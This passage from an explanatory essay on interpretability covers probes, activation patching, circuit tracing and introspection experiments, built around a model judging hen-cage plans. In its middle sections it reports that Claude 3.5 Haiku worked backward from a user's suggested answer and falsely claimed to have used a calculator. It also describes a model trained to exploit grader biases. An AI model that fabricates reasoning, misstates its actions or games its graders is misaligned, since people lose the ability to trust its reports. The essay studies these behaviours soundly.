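The added 1s count the trained network as one more member of the group. If it were no different from the random ones, each of the $B + 1$ networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the trained one would do so with probability $1/(B+1)$, which is the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 random networks this is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to get below 0.05. With 100 it is about 0.0099.

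Suppose a suffering probe is right 92% of the time on the producer's model, while probes on 20 random networks average 84% and the best of them scores 88%. Guessing would score 50%, so the probe beats it by 42 points, and training accounts for about eight of them. The p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If two of the random networks had reached 92%, it would be 3/21, or 0.14.

Twenty networks are enough for only one test. Staff who test 12 layers separately and divide the 5% threshold by 12 would need about 240. Alternatively, they can let the analysis pick the best layer in every network, including the random ones, and compare the best scores. It helps to work out the smallest possible p-value beforehand, because some tests cannot reach the threshold. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the six moral categories fall into two groups that a psychological theory predicts. Six categories can be split into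 two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value could not go below 0.10 for any model.

The test changes some conclusions but not others. When probes judged the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 random versions of the network. This does not prove that BERT ignores sentiment, and its lead over the random versions grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions. For geography, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names, and the final layers of a trained model clearly beat versions with random layers. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) finds the same kind of map in models of up to 72 billion parameters, although several other claims about concepts weakened under matched controls.

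Random weights are one of several useful comparisons:

| Comparison | What it suggests if the original result is clearly better |
|---|---|
| The same sentences with shuffled labels | The probe has found more than a chance pattern |
| The words alone, without context | The network adds something to the vocabulary |
| The same network with random weights | Training contributed to the result |
| An earlier stage of training | Later training contributed to the result |
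| The trained network with a meaningless request | The signal depends on what the request says |

For comparison, Tagliabue and colleagues applied their recipe to word embeddings, which represent a word by the same list of numbers in every sentence. With these embeddings, a pain sentence outscored a control 84% to 88% of the time, so vocabulary explains much of the recipe's success. But when the pain belonged to someone else, scores dropped sharply in all 25 language models, while those from the embeddings mostly did not.

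### Why a random network is a weak rival to retrieval

If the suffering probe beats the random networks, the staff can conclude that training has made suffering easier to read from the activations than the architecture and the words alone would. They still won't know whether the model's verdict depends on that information. The result also isn't evidence against retrieval, because a random network hasn't been trained on any text. A model that had memorised a thousand pamphlets on caged hens would beat it as easily as a model that had worked out what a smaller cage does to a hen.

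A fairer comparison would be with a network that knows everything people have written about hens but cannot reason about a new plan. Staff might try to make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model to recite stock objections regardless of the cage's dimensions. If the suffering signal looked the same in that copy, it would not be a sign of reasoning, but if it looked different, the fine-tuning itself might be the cause. A more basic obstacle is that no one can guarantee that a network with that knowledge does not reason, whereas random weights guarantee that a network has learned nothing.

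Staff can learn more by probing for a quantity that the request doesn't state. The request mentions hens and cages, so a signal for suffering could come straight from those words, but it need not state how much floor space each hen would have. Staff could use unusual cage dimensions that no pamphlet covers. If a probe could then read the floor space per hen from the activations before the model wrote it, and a probe on the words alone could not, the network had probably calculated it. Brauer and colleagues found unwritten intermediate values in much this way. Such a result would be good evidence that the model had worked out that step for itself, though it might have reached the same verdict without it.

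## Interventions: testing which internal steps cause an answer

A model may calculate the floor space per hen without using it in its verdict on the cages. To test whether the verdict depends on that figure, researchers intervene by changing some of the activations partway through the network's calculation and checking whether the verdict changes. Resampling is a similar test for written reasoning.

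### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it may have learned from its training text to go straight from Dallas and state capitals to "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used interventions to find out which it does.

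The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes part of the network's activity:

1. Find the activations that represent Texas while the model processes the question.
2. Run the question again with those activations set to zero, or to their average over many other texts.
3. See whether the model still answers "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger version, pushing groups of features below zero. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, those for Texas weakened, but the features that prepare the model to name a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the features that prepare it to name a capital, the model wrote something that wasn't a capital.

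Ablation can mislead because a network may give a different answer simply because someone has damaged it. Activation patching makes a more specific prediction:

1. Run the same question about Oakland, and save the activations that represent California.
2. Run the question about Dallas, and put the saved activations in place of those for Texas.
3. See whether the answer becomes "Sacramento", the capital of California.

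The answer changed to Sacramento. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain the new answer, and damaging the network would not be expected to produce Sacramento in particular. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, mostly when the replacement was not a US state.

To use patching, researchers need to know what to patch. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Circuit Tracing*, supplies candidates:

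1. Train a more readable substitute for part of the network, built from features much like those of a sparse autoencoder. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million.
2. Run the substitute on one prompt, copying the original's attention patterns and adding a correction for whatever it fails to reproduce.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. The result is an attribution graph.
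4. Delete the weak connections and group features with related meanings.
5. Test the simplified graph by intervening on the original network.

The last step is essential because the graph describes a substitute for the network. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, which made it harder to adjust their explanation to match the results.

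The graph for the Dallas question contained the path through Texas and a shortcut that bypassed it, so two-step reasoning and simple association both contributed to the same word. Each step uses a remembered fact, but the swap to California shows that the model was combining those facts, not just repeating a memorized sentence.

### Planning a rhyme and working backwards

Haiku also planned ahead when writing poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and 70% of the new lines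 ended with the corresponding word.

Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. A plan that exists before the first random draw couldn't explain why a particular answer was one of the 12 objections about the hens rather than one of the 88 approvals, but it might help explain why 12 in 100 answers object.

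When adding 36 and 59, the model used two pathways in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used a memorised table of digit sums to find that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. Replacing the entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. The model applied a memorised entry in a setting that didn't look like addition, so its behaviour is hard to classify as either pure retrieval or pure reasoning.

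In the experiment most relevant to the egg producer, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the attribution graph, it got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved its answer for the cosine away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to arrive at the new one.

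They then replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate. The graph now ran from 64 to its square root, 8, and the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. A reader would see a plausible calculation in both cases, but with the cosine the model had worked backward from the suggested conclusion to the number. In a third case, with a hard cosine and no suggestion, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

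The egg producer's instructions also suggest an answer. Tracing could in principle show whether the feed costs in an approving answer led to the approval, or whether the model chose them to justify it. But the graphs treat the network's attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why Haiku attended to the hint.

### How much of a model tracing covers

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from those successes, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Each graph also explains only one token, while a chain of thought might contain several hundred. In Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the best substitute network matched the model it replaced on 59% of tokens, in line with the original results.

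Newer work extends the evidence to larger models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation disposes a model to write, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

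Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations in that layer at position $t$ in the text. The fraction measures how much a small change in them would shift the final layer's activations at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The average, $\mathbb{E}$, runs over positions and 1,000 prompts, so it reflects an activation's general effect rather than its effect in one context. The network's usual last step then converts the result into scores for words.

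In a simple example from Neuronpedia, a site for exploring such tools, the open model Qwen can output the number of legs on the animal that spins webs without writing out any steps. The intermediate concept, "spider", doesn't appear in the output. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the representations that the lens picks out, models still produced fluent text but performed poorly on more complex reasoning that they had to do internally.

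The lens also makes patching easier. For example, when the prompt is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", replacing the representation of France with that of another country changes the answer. This might happen only because France and Paris share a general Frenchness, so that swapping France really swaps Paris. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, finds this explanation unlikely. In the middle layers, swapping the country was significantly more effective than swapping the answer itself, whereas shared Frenchness should have made the two about equally effective. They were about equally effective on some prompts in the reviewer's own tests with Qwen, so the explanation may still hold in some cases.

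Arithmetic provides stronger evidence. In a problem such as (3 + 4) × 2, the 7 appears in neither the question nor the answer. Intermediate results like this became readable in successive bands of layers, in the order the calculation uses them. A second method, which estimated the representations from average differences in activations, worked in the same bands.

The lens covers only part of a model. It is limited to concepts that fit in a single token, its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the space it describes. It can find the 7 but shows little about how the network added 3 and 4. A commenter on the review tested the lens on a small model that followed hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts. This lead was smaller than the margin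 the commenter had set in advance.

### Two pathways, each of them enough

Even where tracing works, the result of an intervention can have several explanations. Suppose a tiny network evaluates cage plans. Its input $x$ is 1 if the plan gives the hens less room and 0 otherwise. Unit $A$ computes the floor space per hen and switches on if it has shrunk. Unit $B$ stores a memorized complaint about cramped hens and switches on when the plan resembles one from its training data. For the plans we test, $A = x$ and $B = x$, and the network outputs an objection if at least one unit is on.

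| Intervention, with smaller cages | A | B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | Object |
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | Object |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 | Object |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | Approve |

Removing either unit alone changes nothing, so anyone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. This is overdetermination, where several pathways can each produce the same behaviour on their own. Large networks often have this redundancy. For example, when Haiku named Michael Jordan's sport, one pathway from his name promoted "basketball" and another promoted sports in general.

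Now suppose that $B$ is only a backup, which switches on if the plan looks familiar and $A$ is off: $B = x(1 - A)$. Each row of the table would have the same verdict as before, and the two networks would also agree if staff switched on $A$ or $B$ for a plan with larger cages. But with no intervention, $B$ is 1 in the original network and 0 in the one with the backup. The remembered complaint therefore helps cause the objection in the original network but not in the other, and staff can discover this only by recording $B$ as well as the verdict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes real networks that compensate in this way, so that an ablation appears to have no effect.

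Hugging Face's *J-Space* discusses a language model that seemed to use the fact that a text was in Spanish through two separate routes, one for automatic language processing and the other for explicit report and flexible reasoning. An intervention disrupted only the second route, so a researcher who checked only the language processing would have missed the effect.

### Too many explanations that fit

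An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards allow only one explanation. They studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate circuit, meaning every part of the network that might be responsible for some behaviour.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1. A network could do this by checking for "$a$ or $b$" and "not both $a$ and $b$", then testing whether both conditions hold. It could also check for "$a$ without $b$" and "$b$ without $a$", then test whether either holds. These methods give the same answers but use different intermediate steps.

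Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that could perform the whole task with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 and could interpret the units in each circuit in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They also started from two methods the network might be using and looked for places where swapping activations had exactly the effect each method predicted. They found 159 such places in total, including some for each method.

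Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only in a connection that has very little effect, so the totals overstate the number of meaningfully different explanations. But Méloux and colleagues describe most of the explanations as incompatible, and choosing the simplest still left more than one. When they increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, which gives some hope for language models.

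*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a different problem. A researcher who claims that a network follows some algorithm needs a map that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network if this map can be arbitrarily complicated. One assumption is that each layer preserves all the information in the input. A powerful enough map can then recover the input, run the algorithm on it, and choose activations that make the network give the required answer.

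They demonstrated this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, swapping activations had the predicted effect 100% of the time, even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The California swap is less open to this objection because Lindsey and colleagues took the California features from another question and did not train a map to produce "Sacramento".

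### When removing a thought changes nothing

Some experimental models reason without words. These latent reasoning models feed their own activations back in as input for a few steps before they answer, and researchers call each step a latent thought. Earlier work had reported that the thoughts seemed to explore several paths through a problem at once. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same pattern in a control model that had no such feedback. They then removed the thoughts to see whether accuracy fell:

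| Model | Following links in a graph | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered training schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's performance depended heavily on its thoughts in arithmetic but not in the graph task. The version with the altered schedule did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, so thoughts can also make an answer worse.

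The graph result could mean that Coconut ignored its thoughts, or that it used them and had a backup. To investigate, Aswal and colleagues ran the model on a different question and patched in thoughts from the original one. They scored each patch by

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{unpatched}}},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's normal output on the original question. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored that output, and 0 means that it had no effect. On the graph task, patching the thoughts scored about zero, which suggests that the model was getting its answer from the prompt. On arithmetic, patching all the thoughts together restored much of the output.

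Aswal and colleagues also found the directions in the thoughts to which the model's error was most sensitive, and amplified them by up to 100 times. For both Coconut and the control, strongly amplifying these directions changed more answers to graph problems than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree. That is reasonable, but an effect that appears only under extreme amplification is weak evidence that the thoughts matter in ordinary use. The models were also small, and Aswal and colleagues accept that even a successful intervention can have several explanations.

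Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, found more influence. When they transplanted a whole sequence of latent thoughts from one question into another, the answer shifted towards the donor question's answer, and the earliest thoughts mattered most. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) separately examines whether each step is necessary and whether the model needs all its steps before the right answer becomes readable. In a network with redundant pathways, a step can be sufficient to produce the answer without being necessary.

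### Replies to the objection

Researchers can narrow down the explanations that fit by using richer interventions, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for overdetermination. In the tiny network, they could remove both units, switch each one on by itself, and record how the other responds. With thousands of components, though, nobody can test every combination.

Researchers can also restrict the kinds of explanation that count. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's improvement during training. Requiring linear maps therefore removes many of the false matches. But a model may represent some concepts in a more complicated way, and researchers who allow only linear maps will miss those concepts.

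An explanation should also correctly predict cases that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. A map that had captured how the network handles names in general should have been accurate on those names too.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up on complete reverse-engineering in favor of work it can test on practical tasks. On this view, several explanations can coexist if each helps people predict or control a model. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This approach works well if the egg producer only wants to change how often the model objects. It is less helpful if the producer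 wants to know whether to take an objection seriously, because a calculation and a remembered slogan might give equally good control over the verdict.

However, the producer doesn't need to find a single exact explanation. Staff could report every explanation that passes their tests and what those explanations share. If 1,000 circuits fit and all of them calculate the floor space per hen before objecting, it hardly matters which one is right. But if half of them go straight from the word "cage" to the objection, staff still can't tell whether the model considered the space or only reacted to the word.

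### What a positive result for the hens would look like

Suppose the plan describes cages measuring 90 by 43 centimetres, each holding nine hens. That gives each hen 430 square centimetres. The ideal result would be a traced path from the dimensions and the number of hens to the floor space, from there to a representation of harm, and from harm to the objection. Staff would test the path by comparing the plan with a version that puts 13 hens in each cage, leaving each of them about 298 square centimetres. Here are some invented results:

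| Hens per cage in the request | Representation replaced | Objections in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | 12 |
| 13 | None | 55 |
| 9 | Floor space, from the 13-hen request | 53 |
| 13 | Floor space, from the 9-hen request | 14 |
| 13 | Harm, from the 9-hen request | 15 |
| 9 | Farm's name, from another request | 12 |

Replacing the network's representation of floor space has almost the same effect as changing the number of hens. The swap works in both directions, so the effect is unlikely to come from simply damaging the network, and replacing an irrelevant representation has no effect. If the 13-hen request still produced 40 objections after staff replaced the floor-space representation, they would have to look for another pathway, perhaps one that responds directly to the word "13".

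Staff should also predict the results for new cage sizes before running them, and check that the path still works when the request doesn't contain the word "responsible". If the model writes out its reasoning, they would have to replace the floor space wherever it recurs, because the model could otherwise recalculate it from the request. Nobody has published a test like this on a moral objection. A successful test would be strong evidence that the model's verdict depended on a fact it had worked out from the plan, rather than on noise, a fixed artefact or a recited paragraph.

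An intervention would not explain why harm to hens leads this model to object. The connection is in the weights, and two networks with identical weights behave identically under every intervention, even if they were trained differently. Developers might have rewarded objections to small cages, or the model might have absorbed a general concern for animals from its training text and applied it to the plan.

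Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the automated graders that score answers during training. One of these supposed biases favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features that represented the biases cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. This showed that the features were a cause of the behaviour, but Lindsey and colleagues could attribute them to deliberate training only because they knew the model's history.

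Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and the lens showed concepts such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity". Removing the representations of these concepts largely reversed the improvement, so moral concepts that developers had trained into the model were influencing what it did.

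Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can narrow down the origin of the path from harm to objection. Gurnee and colleagues found that after post-training, reactions such as empathy and safety concerns appeared in the model's activations while it was still reading the user's message. If the path were missing before post-training and present afterwards, the staff would know that it formed during post-training, but they would still have to examine the training examples to find out why.

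## Asking the model about its own internal states

Asking a model about its reasoning takes less skill than tracing a path through its network. After one of the 12 objections, the egg producer's staff could ask the model whether it had reasoned its way to the objection or whether some disturbance had produced it. The model would almost certainly reply, and probably fluently, but it is hard to know whether its reply would be evidence of what caused the objection.

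### What a self-report has to do

An introspective report must be accurate, and the state it describes must have caused it, so that a different state would have led to a different report. It must also be something nobody could have inferred from the visible text. A model that describes itself as a neural network is accurate, but it learned that description in training and would give it whatever its activations were. A model that remarks on how often it has mentioned hens is also accurate, but any reader could get the same count from the text.

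These conditions come from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic. He adds a fourth, that the model must represent the state as its own before describing it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because that has become the most likely next word. Lindsey says his experiments give only indirect evidence about the fourth condition.

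None of the conditions refers to consciousness, which is convenient because philosophers and psychologists disagree about what introspection is, even in people. Some think it is closely related to consciousness and others call it an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026).

A plausible explanation can fail all of these conditions. Scientific American reports that when someone asked Claude how it had solved an equation, it gave a textbook method that did not match its inner workings. An account of carrying the 1, for instance, would not describe the two pathways that Haiku used to add 36 and 59. A model can copy such an explanation from its training text. Similarly, "I objected because the hens would suffer" is what almost anyone would write after an objection, whatever had caused it. (A chain of thought, too,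 can leave out what drove the answer.)

### Adding a concept and asking about it

To check a self-report, researchers need to know what the internal state really was. Lindsey's solution was to put something there himself. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents bread. He then added this list, multiplied by a chosen strength $\alpha$, to the activations at one layer during a different conversation:

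$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{bread}}.$$

If the model had only two activations, the bread request might give (5, 1) and the other words might average (2, 2). Subtracting the average gives a bread vector of (3, −1). Adding this vector at a strength of 2 changes activations of (1, 4) to (7, 2).

In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer along with Opus 4, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. When he injected nothing, the released Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials.

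A yes from the model is much stronger evidence of an injection than a no is of its absence. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection. If the model misses 80% of them and never raises a false alarm, a no lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. A yes would be conclusive if the false-alarm rate were exactly zero, but no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If real disturbances were rare, a rate that low could still account for a large share of the yes answers.

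To test whether the injection simply makes the model say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it did not say yes more often. Random vectors had to be stronger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the producer's question, because it concerns whether the model meant what it wrote. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the reply himself with a random word, such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. When he repeated the test with the vector for that word added to the activations before the reply, the model often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for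 having thought of it.

The visible text was the same in both versions, so the text alone cannot explain the change. The effect also did not appear when Lindsey injected the vector after the reply, while the model was reading his question. The model's answer evidently depended on its activations before the word appeared. The model was therefore sensitive to an internal state, and someone could exploit that sensitivity to make it claim an intention it never had.

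### Dropout and Gaussian noise

A bread vector has a meaning, which may push the model towards the answer the researcher is looking for. Researchers at LawZero, an AI safety organisation, avoided this by applying two kinds of disturbance that have no meaning, dropout and Gaussian noise (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026, *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*). Dropout sets each activation to zero with probability $p$ and divides the rest by $1-p$ to compensate. Gaussian noise adds to each activation a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. For activations of (4, 2, 6, 8), dropout with $p = 0.5$ might give (8, 0, 0, 16), and Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ might give (4.1, 1.9, 6.0, 8.2).

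Researchers tested four open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read two sentences, and the researchers disturbed the activations for one of them at every layer. They then asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. Guessing would be right half the time. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all four models were right about 80% of the time or more, and the two Qwen models reached 100%.

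The disturbance might have made the model pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question was. To check, Fornasiere and colleagues again disturbed one of two sentences but asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer only half the time, so a model that always picked it would have scored about 50%. Each model had a range of disturbance strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still answer over 95% of the easy questions correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the range for Gaussian noise was only 0.010 to 0.011, so the control is much less reassuring for that model.

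Naming the disturbance was far harder. With no examples to learn from, only Qwen3-32B showed any sign of telling dropout from noise, and it started with a strong bias towards answering "dropout":

| Qwen3-32B's answers | Weakest disturbance | Strongest disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| "Dropout", when it was dropout | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| "Noise", when it was noise | 4.3% | 15.5% |
| Right overall, with equal numbers of each | about 50% | about 57% |

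The overall score was only 57%, but both kinds of correct answer became more common as the disturbance grew, which a growing bias towards one word could not produce. The pattern was clearer with the near-synonyms "masking" and "jitter", for which the model had little initial bias, but it was absent for unrelated pairs of labels such as "rotation" and "permutation".

The models did better when Fornasiere and colleagues first showed them one sentence with dropout and one with noise, each correctly labelled, and then tested them on a new sentence. With one such pair of examples, Qwen3-32B scored 49% when both disturbances were weakest and 61% when both were strongest. With nine pairs, its average over all strengths was above 70%. Olmo 3.1 32B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 75% depending on the strengths, apparently because it learned to apply the word "dropout" to whichever disturbance was more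 noticeable.

When the researchers swapped the labels in the lesson, Qwen3-32B usually learned less well, by as much as 21 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the model already associated each word with the right disturbance, even though its training included neither disturbance, according to its technical documentation. The result is suggestive, but swapping "rotation" and "permutation" also had an effect, which varied with the relative strength of the disturbances, so the words' other associations evidently matter too.

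### Detecting that something is odd

Lindsey injects a vector for a concept, such as bread, in the middle of a model's calculation. Nothing in ordinary use resembles this, and he accepts that models never met it in training and that the results may misrepresent what they can do in more natural situations. The argument for the method is that a self-report can be checked only if the true state is known, and injection guarantees that it is. But the ability to report an injected state seems to depend heavily on the explanation the model is given. When Lindsey left out the explanation and just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies under injection suggested introspection.

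A model may also detect a disturbance without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither reported an injection in trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But they named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and "apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses.

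Correct names also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was at the later layers. They conclude that the model first detects something abnormal and then guesses at the cause, sometimes correctly because the injection is still making the right word more likely. They compare this to an influential 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour.

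Even a model's report that it has received an injection needs careful controls. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still believe that it can introspect. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post about open-weight models, tests whether injection also shifts answers to unrelated factual questions, and argues that these models are not introspecting.

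Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) report the most damaging result for the egg producer in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They added trials that left the activations alone but stated in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. The two models that had most clearly reproduced Lindsey's result often classified these trials as injections. Even when "the text was manipulated" was offered as a third option, the models could not reliably distinguish manipulated text from injections. So a model might correctly report that something odd had affected its objection, yet be unable to identify whether the cause was a disturbance in its activations or a loaded phrase in the request.

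Singh and colleagues also argue that detection alone would never establish introspection in a strong sense. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow unusually large would give accurate reports that are caused by the internal state and cannot be inferred from the text, yet it would involve no understanding of that state. The producer might still be content with such a rule, provided that it responded to the right kind of alteration.

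Some evidence suggests that the models' alarm is more complicated than this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, reports that detection in open-weight models depends on more than a single direction in the activations, and that false alarms stay at zero across varied prompts. Models may also hold more information about the injected concept than their guesses suggest. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected one of nine concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and recovered up to 1.05 of the $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits that would identify it perfectly. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes it more likely to come up anyway, so this information need not come from introspection.

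### Whether an outsider could do as well

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. This standard, called privileged access, is stricter than requiring a report to be accurate and caused by the state it describes. In an example like the paper's, a doctor takes a sleeping patient's temperature, and the patient wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly announces a fever. The report is accurate and the fever caused it, but it doesn't meet the stricter standard because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

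They were responding to Comsa and Shanahan (2025), who proposed a "lightweight" definition that requires only accuracy and a causal link. In one of their examples, a Gemini model wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged from that sentence whether its sampling temperature was low or high. This is the self-report experiment most directly about ordinary randomness.

Song and colleagues repeated the temperature-reporting experiment with four models from OpenAI and Google, at temperatures from 0 to 2. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, every model nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. When asked for a factual sentence, every model nearly always reported a low one. The models were judging the style of the text. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged another model's from the same prompt and sentence, and they did no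 better than guessing at either.

In other experiments, models do seem to have an advantage over outsiders. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict facts about their own answers, such as whether the answer to a prompt would be odd or even. Each model predicted its own answers better than a second model trained on the same facts did. This may be because a model can run the hypothetical prompt through its own network. Lindsey prefers to call such an ability self-modelling. Staff could still use it to ask a model how it would judge a cage plan that left out the word "responsible", though the prediction wouldn't explain what caused the model's answer.

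Privileged access to a model's own internal states becomes harder to find when researchers remove every clue from the text. An earlier study let models write new sentences, so a model could raise a hidden "morality" score just by writing something kind. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026) instead had four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score that secretly depended on their activations. The models had only small and inconsistent effects on the score. The experiment tested control of internal states, which may be harder than reporting them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

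### How training shapes the answer

Developers train models in how to talk about themselves, which can hide an ability to report internal states or make a model appear to have one. Lindsey found that versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals sometimes reported injected thoughts when none had been injected. Models with no post-training often made the same mistake and showed no net ability to detect injections.

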